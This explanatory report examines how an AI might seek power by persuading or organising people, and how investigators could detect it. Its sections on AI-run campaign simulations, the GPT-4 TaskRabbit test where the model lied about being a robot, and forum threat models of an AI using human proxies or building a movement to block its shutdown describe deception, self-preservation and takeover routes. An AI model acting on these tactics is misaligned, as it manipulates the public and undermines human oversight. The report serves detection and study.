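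The campaigners re-shared one another heavily even when nobody had told them who their teammates were. Each campaigner's nine teammates made up 18% of the other accounts but received 82% of the re-shares. The hashtag probably explains much of this, since at first it appeared only in the campaigners' posts and so identified them to one another.

It is less clear how much of the extra coordination was spontaneous. Orlando and colleagues say they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but they write in the appendix that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the agents were following those instructions, the increase is unsurprising.

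The differences between campaigners and ordinary users may help platforms detect campaigns. Light paraphrasing would not have hidden the campaigners, because the similarity measure compares meaning as well as wording. But nobody told them to avoid detection, and the comparison group included people who opposed the candidate. A harder and more realistic test would compare the campaigners with sincere volunteers all promoting the same candidate.

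### IO Factory

Olejnik and colleagues built a much larger simulation called IO Factory. In it, AI agents called "civilians" stand in for the public, and AI agents called "operators" run the campaign's accounts. A manager agent receives summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance, but never posts. The campaign has ten phases, which begin with research on the audience, move on to writing, spreading and adapting the messages, and end with an evaluation.

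Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, another AI model judges the post, and a fixed formula changes the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

For example, if persuasiveness is 0.5, trust is 0.4, the update rate is 0.1, confidence is 0.8 and the other factors are 1, the score rises by 0.016. If the post argues the other way, the direction is −1 and the score falls by the same amount.

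For each main experiment, Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations with 10,000 civilians. One simulation in each pair also had 1,000 operators and a manager. They measured the campaign's effect, which they call directional lift, as the difference between the two simulations. A campaign with two goals raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three effects were statistically significant. About half the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator's account. The team also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that the system works at that size.

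We can't tell from these figures how far a real campaign would move real people. The formula changes a civilian's score whenever the judge rates a post as relevant and persuasive enough, so adding 1,000 accounts that argue for one side will tend to move the average toward that side. Olejnik and colleagues say they are not estimating real-world persuasion. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the matched simulations had no operators. Isolating it would require a third version in which 1,000 accounts held the same opinion but acted independently.

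Orlando and colleagues' results are similarly limited, because a simulated user who adopts a hashtag doesn't necessarily agree with the campaign, and one model wrote the posts of both the campaigners and their audience. Neither study describes a platform that tries to find and remove the accounts, so neither shows how long a swarm would last. Because the researchers chose the goals, the simulations give some evidence of what AI agents can do when told to run a campaign, but none about whether an AI would start one for itself.

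### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two real campaigns. OpenAI had banned one group of accounts that originated in Russia, which it called "Dark Clark", and another that appeared to originate in Iran, which it called "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks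 to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government issued a denial.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names across about a dozen outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments. These comments attracted few likes, views or replies, but one of the outlets that carried the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.

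OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate a campaign's likely influence on audiences from 1 to 6. When OpenAI published an earlier set of cases in 2024, The Record reported that none scored above 2. The Iranian campaign scored 4 and the Russian one 5, partly because false claims had spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. A high score shows that a campaign reached people but doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

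NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. A platform that removed every fake account might therefore miss the part of a campaign that reaches the most people.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI got much of its information from these reports. In most cases, it did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content, but it could check the successes they described against what had appeared in public.

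In another investigation, which OpenAI published in August, AI-generated social media posts led the company to a Russian operation built around a fake institute, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. Either approach may reveal only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who appeared to use several AI models, in which case no single developer would have all the records.

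### A research centre with unwitting staff

Dark Clark's operators also hired people in Latin America through a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora there and India's relations with the region. Its supposed leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. According to OpenAI, the employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Most of the centre's published material seems to have been their original work. The operators' reports discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing, which helped convince OpenAI that they controlled the centre.

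The centre was part of an effort to change what the public believed, but an investigator who found only the payroll would have seen hiring, wages and workers who didn't know the purpose of their work. If an AI were behind them, all of these would suggest the coordination-led route. The researchers would presumably have stopped if their wages had stopped, but Bolivians didn't need to be paid to believe the rumour about the water supply.

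In this documented case, workers unknowingly supported mass persuasion, although people rather than an AI directed them. The case suggests that workers not knowing a plan's purpose is weaker evidence than it first appears that an AI is seeking power by organising people.

### Whose campaign is it?

OpenAI attributed both of its October cases to human operators. An AI's own campaign might look almost the same to readers and to a platform that saw only the posts. Two possible signs, both untested, are that no person or organisation benefits from the campaign and that its messages favour AI autonomy or oppose oversight of AI.

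Investigators often can't tell who is behind a human campaign, let alone who benefits. OpenAI did not identify the organisation responsible for either October operation, and the Iranian one resembled the work of a commercial firm with an unknown client. A network of fake accounts might also belong to a prankster, a researcher running an experiment, someone building an audience to sell later, or someone who forgot to switch the software off.

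Suppose investigators can't find a beneficiary in 40% of human campaigns and 90% of campaigns that an AI runs for itself. Failing to find a beneficiary would then be modest evidence that an AI is running the campaign for itself, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If one campaign in 1,000 were run by an AI for itself and the rest by humans, there would be about 444 human campaigns with no known beneficiary for every AI campaign with none.

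Many people write messages against AI oversight too. Technology companies may oppose rules that would cost them money, and many citizens sincerely distrust regulation. Governments also have reasons to influence other countries' AI policies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert network from China that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. Its operators used ChatGPT to produce comments and images in which they claimed that the centres were raising families' electricity bills. An AI that wanted more computing power would probably support new data centres, so a covert campaign about AI would not necessarily help an AI.

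An AI could also avoid mentioning AI. It might support a candidate because she opposes the off-switch bill, but post only about her plans for schools and roads. Investigators who searched for praise of AI would not find these posts.

A change in a campaign's aims might be more revealing. Suppose a company tells a group of agents to promote its electric bicycles, and after three months their accounts start attacking a law that would require platforms to remove AI-run personas. The company may never have authorised the political posts. The explanation could still be innocent; for instance, the agents might have been rewarded for attention, and political posts attracted more of it. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the agents' messages with their instructions over time, and a platform, like a job board, usually wouldn't have the instructions.

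## Shifts in public attitudes as evidence of persuasion

An AI gains nothing from a campaign that people ignore, so an investigator could look for changes in public opinion, for example in polls about the off-switch bill. The coordination-led route doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so a change caused by an AI would point strongly to persuasion. But a poll might not detect the change, and even a clear change could have many other causes.

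### Exposure, attitude and action

People have to encounter a message before it can influence them, which researchers call exposure. They may then change their attitude, and after that they may act, for instance by voting. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes the first two steps from the political scientist John Zaller, who called them receiving and accepting. An AI seeking power through persuasion normally needs all three steps, because it gains power only when people do something for it. A partial exception is that politicians read polls, so a large shift in opinion might change a law before anyone voted.

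Attitudes and actions don't always change together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. These participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 points in another, than people who chatted to an AI about something neutral. But the approaches that changed the most minds about a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

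The finding that attitudes and signatures were not linked is less certain than the finding that the conversations affected signing. It rests on comparing 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other. The eight versions differed little in how many signatures they won, so a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. Still, an AI might win votes by getting people who already agreed with it to turn out. That would count as persuasion because it changes what people want to do, but a poll of attitudes to the bill would not detect it.

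### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 UK adults talked by text to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. In conversations averaging nine minutes, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points and one version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8.

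Telling a model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points in total. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

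Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

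In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, but the AI's lead over them disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths. This supports the idea that AI persuades through the amount of information it supplies.

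Most of these effects faded. The table also includes a charity test from the 2026 study and an experiment by Chen and colleagues on college fees for immigrants. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), is the source of the American figure for Lin and colleagues. That figure is lower than Waldron's 3.9 because it covers both candidates' chatbots.

| Experiment | Measure | Straight afterwards | Later |
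|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Share supporting a policy | 13 points | 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Support for a US candidate, 0–100 | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement, 0–100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
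| The same study | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |

A 10-point rise on an agreement scale may mean that many people became a little more or less sure of their views, not that one person in ten changed sides. The 1.9 points that remained after several months are a real but small effect. An AI that wanted lasting support would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

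### Paid attention and ordinary life

In these experiments, the researchers paid people to give the AI several minutes of their attention. Outside an experiment, people can close the window or listen to the other side. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

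Chen and colleagues tested how many people would choose to talk to a political chatbot. Their advertisements on Meta's platforms offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. On that basis, they estimate that advertising to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached.

They also estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–$74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by video advertisement. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot would work as well outside the experiment as in it, while the advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts. The experts' median guess was 14%, which would cut the advertisement's cost to about $7 per voter.

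People may not want to talk with political campaigns. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in the UK to rate their interest in a described exchange with a campaign on a scale from 1 to 7. About half of them considered outreach by AI. The average rating was 3.8. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that even with widespread AI use, most people will still follow little political news and lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

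An AI that people already consult has much less trouble finding an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Such an AI might not need to argue openly. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions, even when the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

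### What a survey could detect

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them. If an AI talks to 1% of the public and raises their support for its position by 10 percentage points, national support rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

To see whether a poll would notice, suppose a pollster asks two independent random samples, some months apart, whether they support the off-switch bill. About half say yes. The pollster wants 95% confidence, meaning no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of people needed in each sample is

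n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

where d is the size of the change, 1.96 comes from the confidence level and 0.84 from the power. A three-point change (d = 0.03) takes about 4,400 people in each sample, and a one-point change takes about 39,000. The 0.1-point change would take about 3.9 million. Two polls of 1,000 people each could reliably detect only a change of about six points.

A popular chatbot could have a larger effect with much weaker persuasion. If 40% of adults used it and it moved their support by two points, overall support would change by 0.8 points. Detecting that change would still take about 61,000 people in each sample. Real polls would need more because their samples are not perfectly random. A larger sample wouldn't help if the people the AI had persuaded were less willing to answer pollsters.

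### What else moves opinion

Suppose polls large enough to detect a small change show that support for the bill has fallen from 55% to 52% in six months. A popular politician might have opposed it, technology companies might have advertised against it, or a factory might have blamed planned job cuts on the cost of complying. Many people might also have started using AI at work, found it helpful and stopped worrying about it, so that their opinions changed because of AI even though no AI tried to change them.

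An experiment can separate the AI's effect from other causes by comparing people who talked to the AI with similar people who didn't. A national poll has no such comparison group. If opinion on a bill often moves by three points anyway, a hidden campaign that shifted opinion by 0.1 point would hardly change the chance of seeing a three-point fall. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the fall would be almost no evidence of AI persuasion.

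Showing that a chatbot's answers changed people's minds would not explain why the answers leaned that way. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that models asked for advice on careers, study and investment usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. This bias might come from enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, so it isn't evidence that the models are seeking more influence for AI.

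### Designs that could find the cause

A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could help if it also recorded their use of AI. Suppose people's answers in two interviews have a correlation of 0.8, and the records show which 1% of them talked to the AI. A panel of about 7,900 people would include about 79 who had, enough to detect a 10-point difference between their change in support and everyone else's. Detecting the same effect with two ordinary polls would take 3.9 million people in each.

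People choose how much to use AI, so those 79 people might be younger than the rest or already changing their minds. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a study that would reduce this problem by randomly giving some of 600–900 people access to a chatbot for six months. The study would log the topics of their questions but not the text. With 200–300 people in each of its three groups, and the same correlation, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about seven to nine percentage points on a yes-or-no question. People in the control group might also use other chatbots.

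*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites several trials lasting three to 12 weeks, which mostly measured things like loneliness, intimacy and dependence. The paper calls for records of conversations over much longer periods, because persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. Existing public collections of chatbot conversations are a poor substitute. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that its collections are not random samples, so they can't show what share of AI users discuss politics.

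Social media research shows that longer political experiments are possible. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer (2026) randomly gave active American users either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, and found that switching to the algorithm shifted their political opinions. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* (Beckwith) describes a team that reordered people's feeds with a browser extension, without relying on the platform.

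A developer could also release a model in some countries a few weeks before others, so that researchers could check whether opinion moved first where the model arrived first. Researchers have used this kind of delay to study an AI writing tool on a petition website, though they studied the petitions, not public attitudes. Measuring attitudes this way would take enormous polls, because it would mean comparing whole populations, and most people in them might never discuss the issue with the model. A scandal in one country during those weeks could also ruin the comparison.

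An audit examines a model's answers instead of its users. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a project led by Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray at UC Berkeley, asks people for their own position on a topic such as abortion and then has them evaluate AI responses. If one side approves of an answer much more than the other, the answer probably favours that side. Auditors could apply the same method to questions about AI oversight and repeat it with each new version of a model. That would reveal a change in slant, but not whether any user had changed their mind. A model that recognised the audit might also give more balanced answers than it gives its users, and audits of chatbots would not find a campaign that an AI ran through fake accounts.

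### When the sign would arrive

A shift in public attitudes would be a late sign of persuasion, because a poll could detect it only after the persuasion had worked. Audits could come much earlier, since researchers can question a model on or before the day of its release. Platforms may also find fake accounts before their posts have changed many minds.

Because the effects of persuasion fade, polls could reveal it even later. An AI that wanted to defeat the off-switch bill in a referendum would do best to concentrate on the last two weeks, so that its arguments were fresh when people voted. A panel survey that interviewed people every three months might not reach them again until after the vote, and by then some people who had changed their minds might have changed them back.

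## Recruits persuaded one at a time, and strategies that mix the two routes

Opinion polls would not show that an AI had persuaded one engineer. But if she controlled access to the building that held its servers, she could be more useful to it than thousands of voters. The experiments in which chatbots moved opinion by about ten points are a poor guide to cases like hers, because they measured averages over many people, and an AI that needs one recruit only has to find the rare person who changes their mind completely.

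Her case suggests an argument that the two routes are really one:

1. An AI that gains power by organising people needs an organisation.
2. An organisation needs recruits.
3. Someone has to persuade recruits to join.
4. So every coordination-led strategy is really a persuasion-led one.

### Taking a wage and adopting a cause

The first two steps are roughly true of large plans, but an AI can also buy help from existing organisations. If it rents a lorry and driver from a haulage company, it can use the company's staff and depot without recruiting anyone.

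The third step uses "persuade" more loosely than the conclusion does. In everyday speech, a recruiter persuades someone to take a job by offering enough money, but an offer of £60 doesn't make the courier want the AI to have hard drives.

Even if some recruits do have to adopt the cause, that doesn't make every coordination-led strategy persuasion-led. If an AI won over three engineers and paid 200 other people who had never heard of its aims, most of its help would still disappear if the payments stopped. The same reasoning would also make every persuasion-led strategy coordination-led, because the Russian front centre in Latin America needed paid staff to influence the public.

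The argument is right that the three engineers may be the people the AI can't do without. Recruiting them is a different problem from winning over a mass audience. A campaign that annoys 10% of its readers can carry on, but an engineer who refuses might report the approach. Suppose each engineer has a 5% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of reporting the AI and an 85% chance of doing neither. If the AI approached one after another until somebody agreed or reported it, a report would come before an agreement two times out of three.

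Reports from people who turned an AI down are a plausible sign that it is recruiting people one at a time, though nobody has tested this. The AI could make such reports less likely by starting with people who already confide in it and asking for a little more each time, so that no single request seemed worth reporting.

### Four questions about a helper

No investigator can run the whole removal test, but four other questions are easier to answer: whether the helper would stop if the pay stopped, if the employer proved to be an AI, or if they knew the purpose, and whether the AI could easily replace them. An investigator could ask the helper the first three, although people often predict their own behaviour badly.

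The cases below are hypothetical, and the answers are judgements.

| Helper | If pay stopped | If the employer proved to be an AI | If the purpose were known | Easy to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting courier | Stops | Probably continues | May well stop | Yes |
| Paid influencer | Stops | Uncertain | May well stop | Yes, though her followers' trust is not |
| Devoted chatbot user who campaigns for a model | No pay to stop | Already knows | Continues, if the purpose is to keep the model | Yes, if many users feel the same |
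| Politician who relies on an AI's advice | No pay to stop | Already knows | Probably stops, if the AI is serving itself | No |

Suppose the influencer is a fitness instructor who gets £500 for each video attacking the off-switch bill. She is a paid helper, like the courier, but her followers get nothing for opposing the bill and would go on opposing it if her payments stopped. An investigator would find it easier to classify each helper separately than to give the whole arrangement one label, which would require deciding whether the instructor or her followers mattered more.

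The politician is an example of persuasion without a mass audience. He might ask an AI to summarise every bill and then vote as it recommends. Because he already trusts the AI, it could sway his votes by slanting the summaries slightly, without having to argue with him. In Raven's terms, this is influence through apparent expertise, which depends on his trust in the source. Evidence that the AI had slanted its summaries to protect itself could therefore end its influence over him, but similar evidence might have no effect on the devoted user, who wants the model to survive.

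The question about pay helps most to tell the routes apart. Whether the helper knows an AI is involved helps much less, because helpers on either route may know. Luna's shop staff knew and kept working for wages, while a devoted user knows and helps for free. Asking about the purpose reveals what the AI has to hide, and so what an investigator could tell its helpers to make them stop. The question about replacement shows where to expect patient, private persuasion, since an AI has little reason to spend months persuading a courier it could easily replace.

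### The TaskRabbit worker

The man whom GPT-4 hired through TaskRabbit in a 2023 test asked the second question himself. *The TaskRabbit example*, a transcript from ARC Evals, the group that ran the test, shows that deception played a smaller part in the episode than people often suggest when they cite it as an early case of an AI recruiting a human by deception.

The researchers gave the model an overall goal of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. They also told it to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. Since the model had no web browser, a researcher carried out its commands and described the screen in text.

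The model offered $20, and within half an hour the worker had opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate the problem to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent him the CAPTCHA, and he solved it. When the site showed a second one, he asked, apparently joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, so it claimed to have a vision impairment. He solved the second CAPTCHA too, but it timed out before the model submitted his answer, and the researcher ended the test without the model having logged in.

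He had already finished the job when the model lied to him, so the lie cannot be why he took it. It might be why he solved the last CAPTCHA, but nobody knows whether he would have refused if the model had told the truth. Money doesn't fully explain his help. He had recorded an hour's work and asked for a good review before the model sent him any CAPTCHAs, so he seems to have solved the two CAPTCHAs as a favour or in the hope of a review. The model gave him five stars and a 10% tip.

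The episode is mostly coordination-led, with some goodwill at the end. It shows that a 2023 model could write a job advertisement, manage a cooperative worker and invent an excuse, but not that the model was seeking power, since people chose the goal, paid the bill and suggested the step that led to the lie.

### Chail and the chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. Krook treats this as a case of a chatbot encouraging a man to commit a crime, and suggests that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty too.

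The order of events makes the Chail case a poor example of recruitment. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), Chail told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. The judge found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic.

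The chatbot, Sarai, did affect Chail. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and another thought its support might have strengthened his intentions. Chail also said that the prospect of being with Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

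But the chatbot had also told him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided that he wasn't a killer and walked up to an officer. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The chatbot therefore helped both to sustain the plan and to end it, and nothing in Hilliard's account suggests that it had a goal of its own. The case shows that a chatbot can matter a great deal to a vulnerable person, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could give somebody a new cause.

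A more recent lawsuit describes something much closer to recruitment. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over his son's suicide. The suit alleges that Gavalas came to believe that the chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. He went there with knives to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, which never appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* adds that, according to the family, he was following the chatbot's commands to "liberate" it, and that it had adopted a persona he never asked for. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* draws on chat transcripts as well as the lawsuit, and describes missions to obtain a robot body at real addresses.

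These are allegations. Google says that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. If the family's account is right, he acted without pay because his beliefs had changed, but he also relied on instructions on where to go. Under the removal test, that is a mixture, because he would have stayed at home if either the beliefs or the instructions had been missing. It still wouldn't prove that Gemini wanted a body, because a model playing a part in a science-fiction story could have sent the same messages.

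### Users who campaigned for a model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English and found that users often called the model a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend.

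No one was paying these users, and they knew that GPT-4o was an AI. They protested partly because they had become attached to the model, and their protest appears to have kept it available for longer. An AI might benefit from the persuasion-led route in this way. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on 1,482 English posts collected from X over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, with some doing both.

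Many people also objected to losing a choice. Posts that mentioned this were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but the difference in how often they expressed grief was not statistically significant. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had treated its customers, and the company would have had commercial reasons to listen to them regardless of how they felt about the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent users who did not post.

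The second campaign was less successful. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust" and announced an organised campaign. In May, the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) was still asking for the model back, at least for paying users. By its own count, the movement had produced more than a million posts, but that doesn't show how many people took part, since the accounts in Lai's sample posted about four times each in nine days.

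None of this shows that GPT-4o was seeking power. Lai studied public posts, not people's conversations with the model, and did not examine whether it had encouraged anyone to protest. People defend products they like, and many of these users thought the model had helped them. A campaign to save a model is therefore weak evidence that the model organised it. The evidence would be much stronger if conversation records showed the model raising its own retirement unprompted and suggesting whom to write to. Even then, it might have got the idea from users who had already brought it up.

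### Volunteers who took directions from AI agents

People who are neither paid workers nor devoted believers might also help an AI. In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, several AI agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and pursue goals that people set for them. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wrote a story, recruited a master of ceremonies and drew 23 people to an event in San Francisco in June 2025.

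The AI agents aimed to bring together 100 people. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that they took 33 days and at one point relied on a 93-person email list that had never existed. In a later project, they looked for volunteers to clean up parks. They found six for one park and three for another, and postponed the smaller clean-up. Meanwhile, AI Digest reports that one volunteer cleaned a park in Philadelphia on their own initiative and submitted before-and-after photographs.

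The volunteers took directions from AI agents without pay, and there is no sign that the agents had changed the volunteers' beliefs. They presumably came because they were curious or liked clean parks. An AI could get unpaid help by finding people whose goals already matched its apparent purpose and giving them a time and a place. The photographs from Philadelphia show that an enthusiastic volunteer may also send proof of a finished physical task, so such proof is a weaker sign of paid work.

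### Human proxies

Two forum posts describe how an AI might combine persuasion and organisation on a much larger scale. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power by choosing human proxies and helping them to take over a country. Its evidence is that people such as Lenin and Napoleon have taken over countries. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, so the post argues that an AI controlling such a ruler would need little more. The AI could back many candidates at once, drop those who failed and, like Lenin, wait for a crisis.

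The post names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets. It predicts that they would be unusually easy to win over, because they already believe AI will turn out well and are fond of what they have built. A company under an AI's influence could insert spyware into the code its models write for customers, and reach almost a billion people through its chatbot.

In this plan, the AI persuades a handful of people and relies on organisation to direct everyone else. The proxy's soldiers and officials would follow orders for the usual reasons, such as pay, fear and habit, and might never hear from the AI.

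The post answers several objections. One is that power resembles an efficient market, in which rivals notice an unusual advantage and react to it. The post accepts that this is mostly true but points out that revolutions still happen. Another objection is that successful dictators were lucky. The post replies that many of them planned their rise for years, and that backing many candidates reduces the need for luck. If each of 100 proxies had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But every extra proxy is also another person who might talk, and one confession could lead investigators to the other 99.

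A more serious problem is that a proxy who takes power needs the AI less. The post suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but it wouldn't help an AI control the dictator. The AI would have to remain indispensable or keep persuading the dictator, who would have more power than anyone else in the country to switch it off.

There is also little evidence that people in high office would be easy to persuade. The post relies partly on "AI psychosis", an informal term for cases in which people lose touch with reality while talking to chatbots, and concedes that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average. One commenter doubts that AI will surpass people at persuasion soon, since evolution has shaped human minds for persuasion in a way it hasn't for mathematics. The finding that AI out-argued elite debaters in text is evidence against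 this view, but winning a typed debate is very different from gaining control over a head of government.

Another commenter proposes a more modest version, in which a likeable but not especially intelligent AI attracts several talented people who then cooperate on its behalf, for instance by winning over a politician who normally avoids computers. They might do this without being asked. But the commenter also observes that the people who say they love a model are mostly not the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful.

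### A movement first, direct action later

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* reverses the order of targets. It describes a hypothetical AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't safely seize infrastructure. The AI runs in one large data centre and can't copy itself elsewhere without losing much of its ability, so people could shut it down. It therefore builds public support until shutting it down would be politically painful, and only then pursues its real goals.

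This post argues that winning over the AI's corporate caretakers would be too risky. The company might split unless the AI convinced all its leading figures at about the same time. Even if the AI managed that, alarmed legislators, voters or foreign governments could intervene. The two posts therefore differ on whether control of a few insiders would be enough, and the answer probably depends on how quickly outsiders would notice and act.

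The movement would need more than fanatics, because opponents could easily discredit them. The post suggests that the AI would use the same material to send different messages to different audiences. Believers would find a religion in it, while more practical people would see a metaphor for a prosperous partnership with AI. The most cynical readers would conclude that the AI was going to win and that they had better join it. As in most political movements, some followers would be opportunists who had not been persuaded of the cause.

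The post recommends treating such layered messages as a sign of an attempt at control. These messages would be a poor sign on their own because, according to the same post, political parties and organised religions probably work largely this way.

It also acknowledges that AI progress would have to stall for an extended period at a level where an AI could sway the public but not take over directly. One AI would also have to be far ahead, because otherwise a rival might try a faster method first. The post rates the present situation at only 2 out of 10 on that condition. Someone might also notice the movement early and stop it, though the post argues that the people best placed to do so may profit from the AI or share its declared philosophy.

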